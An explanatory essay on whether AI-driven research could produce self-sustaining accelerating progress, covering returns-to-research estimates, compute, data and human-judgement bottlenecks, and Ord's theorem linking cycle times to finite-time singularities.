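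Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses it for λ divided by β, a ratio called the return to research, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but they otherwise differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%. With λ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the ratio is still 2, but the exponent is only 1.1 and each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%. Most published estimates are of the ratio, so they can indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

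### The objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work, and a machine that improves itself would face the same problem. Thorstad therefore doubts that its growth could keep accelerating. There is good historical evidence that progress gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. For AI itself, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Each unit of AI progress has also cost more than the last.

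An earlier post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) made a more pessimistic version of the objection. It compared designing machines to chess, where returns diminish severely. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, it grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post presented this as plausible, which is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably" but does not show that returns in AI research diminish as they do in chess.

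Thorstad's point corresponds to β being above zero in Jones's equation. Those who disagree with him usually accept this but argue that the number of AI researchers would double whenever the technology became twice as good, because the same chips could run twice as many copies. The number of human scientists does not grow this way. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much more research is needed to keep the same growth rate after efficiency doubles. In the equation, the research needed rises by a factor of 2 raised to the power β/λ. If that factor is 1.6, doubling the number of AI researchers is more than enough and progress accelerates, but if it is 4, progress slows down, as Thorstad expects.

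This reply depends on the copies being useful. A thousand copies of one model may have more similar ideas than a thousand people, which would lower λ and raise the amount of research needed. An explosion could therefore still happen despite diminishing returns, but the ability to copy researchers does not guarantee it.

### What past research suggests

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return to research for the American economy and for five areas of software. The last column below, calculated from their estimates, shows the factor by which research must grow to maintain the growth rate each time efficiency doubles. Copied AI researchers could keep up wherever this factor is below 2.

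| Area | Return to research (λ/β) | Uncertainty | Research needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, overall productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 16 times |
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.5 times |
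| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.2 times |

(Linear programming is a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, and SAT solvers are programs that solve logic puzzles. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, covers how little practice it needs.)

Software looks much more favourable to a self-sustaining loop than the economy as a whole, but most of the ranges include 1. In computer vision, the area in the table closest to today's AI systems, the estimates give a probability of more than three-quarters that the value is above 1.

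The evidence behind these ranges is thin. For every software area except chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress, an average doubling time over several years. They combined it with the number of people publishing in the area and a very broad initial guess about the return. The number of authors is a crude measure of research effort, and a different count would have given different results. Even for the American economy, with 66 years of data, they could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

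The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a shared computing platform, so Erdil and colleagues could compare the number of tests each day with 255 measurements of the program's efficiency. Their estimate of 0.83 is below 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The estimate is also for the return to testing, which uses mainly computing power, so it may not apply to an increase in AI labour.

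The same data show that a popular shortcut for estimating the return to research can mislead. The shortcut divides technology's growth rate by that of research effort, which gives the return if both grow at steady rates. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, which suggests a return of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The estimate can be too high because a field may improve quickly for years on easy early gains before it settles to the pace that its research effort can sustain.

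Cunningham and colleagues cite these estimates, along with work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), as evidence that better algorithms alone do not lead to the next ones fast enough for progress to accelerate, so AI must also contribute to the research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that experts still disagree about whether AI could contribute enough because the data and models are flawed.

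### The three-factor condition

Jones's model with copied researchers describes a company that has already automated all its research. AI companies have not, so Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also works when people, AI systems and experiments all contribute. It follows an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

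return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The product of the three elasticities is above 1 if a 10% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 10%. The return to research is again λ/β. In the fully automated model, doubling efficiency doubles the labour, so the other two elasticities multiply to exactly 1 and the condition reduces to λ being greater than β.

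Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research with a shortcut, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They took both to be tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. The figure for inputs reflects staff numbers and computing capacity, which have each grown at about that rate.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how algorithms affect capability. Across models, doubling the training compute is associated with an increase of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 in their formula. They assumed that an algorithmic improvement that halves the compute a model needs raises capability as much as doubling the compute available. This is doubtful, because research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

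The remaining factor, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, is the least well measured, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

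They then compared this threshold with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later estimated. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. A fourfold uplift spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, even before allowing for the smaller gain to research as a whole. The number of points is also approximate, because the staff gave their estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

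At 9% a point, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. An outside boost that makes algorithms 10% better would produce further gains of 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. A loop below the threshold can therefore more than double the effect of new chips or staff, but it cannot sustain acceleration once they stop arriving. For the same reason, METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 does not show that the loop has passed the threshold.

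### How much the result depends on the estimates

Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, from 2.5-fold a year for the main training phase of the largest models to a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year for all methods combined. They used only the threefold figure in their calculation. The table repeats their calculation with the other estimates and changes nothing else. These results do not appear in their paper.

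| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at about 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With Ho's estimate, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least about 7% to research effort. The staff survey implies 9%, which is enough. A pace of about sevenfold a year is the threshold between a loop that sustains itself and one that does not.

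This reversal depends on the other figures staying the same. If algorithms improve tenfold a year because research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower. The loop would fall back below 1 if effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year. A smaller uplift would also bring it below 1. If AI has only doubled what researchers produce, each point has added about 4%, which is too little even with tenfold progress.

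The tenfold estimate is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Combined with tenfold algorithmic progress, the formula implies that the best models' scores should have risen by about 25 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released about 14 months apart, differ by 20 points, or roughly 17 a year, which is almost exactly what the formula gives for threefold progress. For tenfold progress to fit, the effect of algorithms on capability would have to be about 4.5. The gain needed per point then rises to about 11%, and the loop is again too weak to sustain itself. A comparison of two models is rough, but it shows that replacing a single estimate can produce a misleading answer.

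A different error, overestimating the return to research, would mean the loop is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that return with the same shortcut that exaggerated Stockfish's return almost threefold. If the shortcut exaggerates the return for AI as much, each ECI point would have to add about 45% for the loop to sustain itself.

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little help to doing much of the coding. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added more than 15%, and the loop may already have reached the threshold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects a sudden improvement.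 In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and they have since solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that AI research is like mathematics in rewarding persistence and the ability to exploit many easy opportunities. The comparison is strongest for research with a clear score, where AI systems already do well.

On current evidence, the loop is probably below the threshold, mainly because the fourfold uplift that puts it close is likely an overestimate. But the margin is small and the estimates are uncertain, so there is little assurance that the next few generations of models will stay below it.

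### Naam's larger gap

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger, and a moderate increase in AI's usefulness to researchers would be enough to achieve that. Both conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

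A lower estimate of AI's current contribution could explain the whole difference. With the return to research at 1 and the effect on capability at 6.5, the three-factor formula gives a loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself if the total uplift over the same 16 points is about 1.3 to 1.6 times. Cunningham and colleagues' formula would therefore give a gap close to Naam's if the uplift were 1.4 times, the lower end of METR's survey, rather than the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

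Naam's evidence also suggests a smaller contribution. OpenAI reported that its models, working without human help, succeeded 86% of the time on internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes both in July and over the first seven months of the year. On METR's tests, Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of three hours. The tasks are different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but Naam takes the size of the gap as a sign that real AI research is much harder for models than benchmarks suggest.

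These data are more informative about full automation than about the loop as it works now. A model that needs a correction every 15 minutes cannot run a research project alone, but it can still save its supervisor most of a day's work. Success rates without help therefore probably understate how much AI adds when people can correct it. Naam is right that a loop without people would need to be much more reliable, because an early mistake in a long project can ruin everything that follows.

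According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. Since September, METR has found such a sign in its study of one company, Anthropic, which weakens this part of Naam's wider case. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and called for better data.

### The slower loop through revenue and investment

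All of these calculations hold compute fixed, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a skilled office worker, which might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. The profit pays for more chips, which run more AI workers and train better models, which earn more. This is not strictly self-sustaining acceleration, because compute is growing, but AI pays for the growth, so it could continue without new outside money.

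In an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues developed a general method for combining such loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by adding economic effects to the three-factor condition. Income from AI can pay for training compute and data, which improve models directly. It can also pay for the compute that researchers use to run experiments and AI assistants, which improves algorithms. The strengths of these loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1, even if the software loop alone is below 1.

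Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much economic help the software loop would need to sustain itself. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops have to supply the other 0.44. Suppose all of it comes from spending on training compute, which has the same effect on capability as better algorithms (6.5). Each ECI point would then have to increase the income available for investment by 0.44/6.5, or about 7%. If the extra money also paid for experiments and AI assistants, a smaller increase would be enough.

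For the economy as a whole, raising output by 7% per point is far from achievable at present. The best models have gained roughly 17 points a year, so output would have to more than triple every year. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years.

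For AI companies, 7% is somewhat plausible. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, or around 6% for each ECI point. But only part of that growth comes from better models. Companies have also found new customers for models they already had, and a company that improves its model may take most of its new revenue from rivals. If every company then tries to buy more chips, chip prices rise and the same money buys less compute.

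*Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that, in the debate over METR's findings at Anthropic, some sceptics attribute the company's faster progress to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR rejected this explanation only for training compute. Compute for experiments may still have contributed, and a company that can afford more experiments because its models sell well is benefiting from the economic loop.

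The economic loop is slower than the software loop because building chips and data centres takes much longer than installing a new algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so the money available depends largely on what investors expect future models to earn. Investors who expect rapid progress can fund much of the compute before the revenue exists, but if they lose confidence, the loop can weaken even while the models keep improving.

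## What can run short and stall the loop

Most estimates of the loop's strength treat research effort as a single quantity. But a company combines researchers, chips and data, and a shortage of one can cancel the benefit of having plenty of the others. How much a shortage matters depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. A bakery short of bakers can buy a dough mixer, because machines and labour partly substitute for each other. If it is short of flour, more bakers will not help, because flour and bakers are complements.

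When a process needs several inputs together, the others limit progress even if one becomes almost free. Suppose that producing a model takes two steps, each costing $50 million. A hundredfold improvement in the first step cuts its cost to $0.5 million and the total from $100 million to $50.5 million, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further improvement in the first step cannot more than double the original efficiency. Similarly, if a research team spends half its time on coding and half on decisions, and AI speeds up only the coding, the team's overall speed cannot more than double.

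Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when their relative price changes by one percent. If it is below 1, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed eventually stops helping. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) gave AI labour and compute equal weight and calculated where progress would stop speeding up if AI labour grew without limit while compute stayed fixed.

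| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy imply limits of roughly 2 to 100 times. One for American manufacturing is about 0.7.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

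Two analyses of the same data gave opposite answers about whether research labour can substitute for compute. With all research compute counted as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. With the input measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

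The answers differ because an hour of computing became cheaper, while the biggest training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment on that scale rose faster than wages. In the first analysis, companies bought more computing as it got cheaper, as they would if it were a substitute for labor. In the second, they kept paying for large experiments even as the price rose, as they would if experiments and labor were complements.

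Neither answer is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The first estimate fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89) when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

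Even a moderate dependence on compute could keep progress from accelerating. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated the return to research at 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that returns this high would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, if there were no other bottleneck. But Ho and Whitfill also considered a case where the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1 and compute makes up two-thirds of research spending. In that case, extra labour counts for only a third as much, the returns drop to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows down.

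### Compute for training

Another reason training compute could be a bottleneck is that some of the most important algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One widely used estimate is that algorithmic efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested raised training efficiency less than 10-fold. Published estimates for the ones they could not test multiplied that by less than another 10, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

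Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. The Transformer replaced an older type of neural network called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and added the other improvements, which gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so the total is mostly extrapolation.

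If the extrapolation is roughly right, progress would be much slower without growth in compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, if a company had already had 2023's computing power in 2017 and adopted the Transformer that year, other improvements would have made its training at most about 10 times as efficient by 2023, a gain of about 1.5 times a year. The calculation that put the strength of the feedback loop at 0.56 assumed a threefold gain every year. With a gain of 1.5 times, the strength is about 0.2. The true value is probably higher, because these figures leave out better data and most of post-training, including the methods that teach models to reason at length.

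A shortage of compute could also keep researchers from discovering algorithms that work best in large runs, because these may look unimpressive in small tests. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because companies kept making their runs bigger. If compute were fixed, people or AI systems might look for methods that suit the chips they have.

Past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked, which suggests that future progress would be slow too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows that the same finding can also support the opposite conclusion, because each increase in compute may make new algorithms useful, and today's chips may already be enough for many that nobody has found. The first conclusion is better supported because it rests on measurements, while the second depends on algorithms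 that may not exist.

### Data

Studies usually count any improvement that more compute cannot explain as algorithmic progress, including improvements from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer for this reason. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that data explains a large share of recent gains. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mainly to training on more data that was closer to the tasks people care about. AI companies also pay experts to write problems and worked answers. If progress depends on producing such data, AI that only invents better algorithms will not speed up progress much.

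Millidge relied on experience in the field and gave little detailed evidence, but proposed a test, which was to train old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did this with public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

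The result may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han trained only small models, which benefit more from careful filtering because bad text uses up their limited capacity. Their method also does not count a design's role in making large training runs possible, which they consider the main contribution of model research.

Most of the datasets were selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by filtering it. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, people will probably add new data to the internet too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. But AI systems could do much of the work on data themselves. They can filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best version. In mathematics and coding, they can also attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check.

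Better algorithms might also let models learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others which argues that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, so data would not become a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found instead that new image recognition algorithms mostly saved compute. Historical data may not resolve this. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* cautions that the effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate because both improved at the same time.

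### Human judgement

Even with plenty of chips and data, progress could depend on the tasks that AI cannot do, such as choosing which problems to study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI takes over the others, people concentrate on what is left.

Even with unlimited AI labour, research could become at most about 6 times as fast if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times as fast if it can do 90%, assuming the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses, 0.61. If no task could substitute for another, the limits would be 2 and 10 times the current speed. If choosing problems stays a human task, then, AI could speed up research greatly, but the acceleration would eventually stop.

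In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. AI also has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. Otherwise, automating more tasks just spreads the same chips across more work.

Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent trends, using METR's time horizons to measure how quickly AI takes over tasks. Each condition for an explosion holds if its value is above 1. The value was 3.45 for automation and only 1.07 for efficiency, and both uncertainty ranges extend below 1. In simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Better data on how fast efficiency is improving would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

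The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, and a shortage of that compute could stop an explosion that the model allows. It also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A research director might need only an hour to choose between two projects, so the model would treat that choice as easier to automate than a month of coding. If judgement turns out to be the hardest part to automate, Tadepalli's estimate for automation is too high.

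### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson argues that estimates from the wider economy exaggerate how much AI research depends on compute. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. Most importantly, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments then grows along with research labour, even though the number of chips is fixed.

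This works only if experiments do not have to grow along with the largest models. Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so companies could run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against the extreme version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends entirely on the number of large experiments. It does not show that progress would continue if the largest models stopped growing, because if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from that growth.

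The limits in Davidson's table also depend on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important at the start. A reader of the post illustrated the problem by imagining a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher. The same formula would absurdly imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could work only about four times as fast as that one person. The true limit is higher than the table shows if AI research is short of labour today, and lower if it is already short of compute.

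In a post, Davidson argued that compute was unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well do so later. Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone could, within a year, match the gains from using at least 100,000 times as much training compute. Davidson described the post as hastily written, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

### How a company could test for a compute bottleneck

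It is hard to tell from past data which of these views is right, because companies increased staff and compute at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, and using AI in place of people to save money.

A company could test how much compute limits AI research by giving some teams ten times as much AI labour, others ten times as much compute, and others both. If extra labour alone produced most of the gain from increasing both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. If extra labour alone produced almost nothing, adding millions of AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. A tenfold increase is more informative than doubling because an explosion would involve far more labour than any company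 has today.

The company would also need to check whether the discoveries still worked in a large training run. Otherwise, the teams with little compute might appear to do well by finding improvements that help only small models. Very few companies can afford this check. Cunningham and colleagues offer a much cheaper but weaker alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

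### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Bottlenecks could also make AI progress very uneven. A computer can check the results of mathematics and coding, but feedback in biology often requires slow or expensive experiments. This difference could lead to the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model. The feedback loop requires only the ability to improve algorithms, so AI research could keep accelerating while progress in other fields stayed slow.

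Such a split might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system focused on narrow goals might discover a method for learning from far fewer examples. AI could then improve quickly in fields where data is scarce. Even narrow progress could have large effects, since software and computer security are among the fields with checkable results.

The loop may also speed up only part of AI research. In the example of the two $50 million steps, a 10% gain in the first step's efficiency initially makes the whole process about 5% more efficient. Once the first step is a hundred times as efficient, another 10% gain adds only about 0.1%. A loop that started with a strength of 1.2 would fall below 1 before the first step was one and a half times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, an acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then stalls at the next bottleneck.

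A spurt can also end when an algorithm has little room left to improve. If a program already uses a chip at half its theoretical capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results take little compute to check, such as in making finished models run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new types of model, where a proper test may require a large training run.

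There is some evidence that AI systems use up easy improvements quickly. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people also compete. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People kept finding more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model might get further before it stalls. For a short burst of progress to become sustained acceleration, new models would have to improve the parts of the process that held their predecessors back.

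## How the length of each cycle shapes the growth

In the equation for fully automated research, an improvement starts to help as soon as it is found. In practice, a company first has to test the idea, train a model that uses it and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to the ones it causes.

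Even in a mathematical model, AI ability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely, because every kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. An explosion could still begin with a rising growth rate, but it would then settle into very rapid exponential growth and eventually level off.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

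Ord illustrates the idea with a simplified version of Solomonoff's speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that makes computers faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total, so computer speed in this model reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year.

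Now suppose no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to build the new machines. The first five doublings are unaffected and take 46.5 months altogether. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later doubling.

| Doubling | Time it takes with no minimum | Total | Time it takes with a one-month minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
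| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6th | 3 weeks | 47.25 months | 1 month | 47.5 months |
| 10th | 34 hours | 47.95 months | 1 month | 51.5 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 48 months | 1 month | 61.5 months |

From then on, the doubling time no longer falls, so growth is exponential and computers become about 4,000 times as fast every year. For anyone living through such a period, the length of the minimum would matter far more than its existence. The one-month minimum removes the infinity, but it delays a millionfold gain (20 doublings) by only 13.5 months. With a one-year minimum, the same gain would take 21 years.

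In the original model, set out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this halving time would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. How soon growth became infinite depended on spending. If one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community at the starting price, it took 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that budget it took 21.51 years, less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not expect growth to be literally infinite, but thought it very likely that the scientific community would in effect grow at least 100-fold.

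### Why smooth equations reach infinity so easily

Most recent models of the feedback loop use an equation of the form

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is AI ability or efficiency, and k sets the initial speed. Jones's equation takes this form once AI supplies all the labour. If r is 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The fraction is a half when r is 2 and about 93% when r is 1.1. Times that shrink by a fixed fraction always add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity at a finite date.

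In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents closer and closer to 1, and was surprised to find that any exponent above 1 is enough for A to reach infinity in a finite time. If A starts out growing at 10% a year, it reaches infinity after 10 years with an exponent of 2, after 100 years with 1.1, and after 1,000 years with 1.01.

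In this family of equations, growth is either exponential or slower, or it runs to infinity. Other equations allow something in between. One of them is

dA/dt = k × A × log A

which could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Successive doublings then take times roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any limit. Growth is faster than exponential, since the growth rate itself keeps doubling at regular intervals, yet A is finite on every date. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in a closely related equation is enough to bring the infinity back.

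The general rule for an equation dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is always positive, is that the time needed to reach infinity equals

∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

This integral adds up the time A takes for each small increase. If the total is finite, growth is singular; otherwise, A grows forever without reaching infinity.

Ord accepts that on smooth equations alone, growth between exponential and singular would be a minor special case, because a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push a process out of that range. Such growth becomes the normal case once cycles take time.

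### Ord's theorem

When a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, which comes out louder and enters the microphone again. The volume rises in steps because sound takes time to travel from the speaker to the microphone, though the rise seems smooth. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. In AI development, the steps can last months or years, so ignoring them is much riskier.

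Suppose ability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of the current level. Ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each cycle takes six months, these five cycles take two and a half years. The matching smooth equation reaches infinity at the end of the first six months, when the stepwise version has only doubled. The stepwise version keeps growing but remains finite after any number of cycles.

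To turn this into a theorem, let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the amounts they add to A. Ord proved that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if,

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite total, and
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + ... grows without limit.

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the cycle times have no finite total, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date.
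2. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never rises above the starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many cycles.
3. If both conditions hold, pick any level, however high. Some finite number of cycles carries A past it, and those cycles all finish before the date on which the cycle times run out. A therefore passes every level before that date.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. A process that fails it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per cycle. For example, if the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, four cycles take just over two years, 11 take just over three and 31 take just over four, and the total time grows without limit.

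Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had come close to this boundary with smooth equations, in a model where computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster. Growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but singular, reaching infinity in finite time, if it rises with the square of knowledge. By the theorem, a two-year first cycle leads to infinity in about 3.3 years if successive generations of machines work 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on times as fast as the first, but never does if they work only 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on times as fast.

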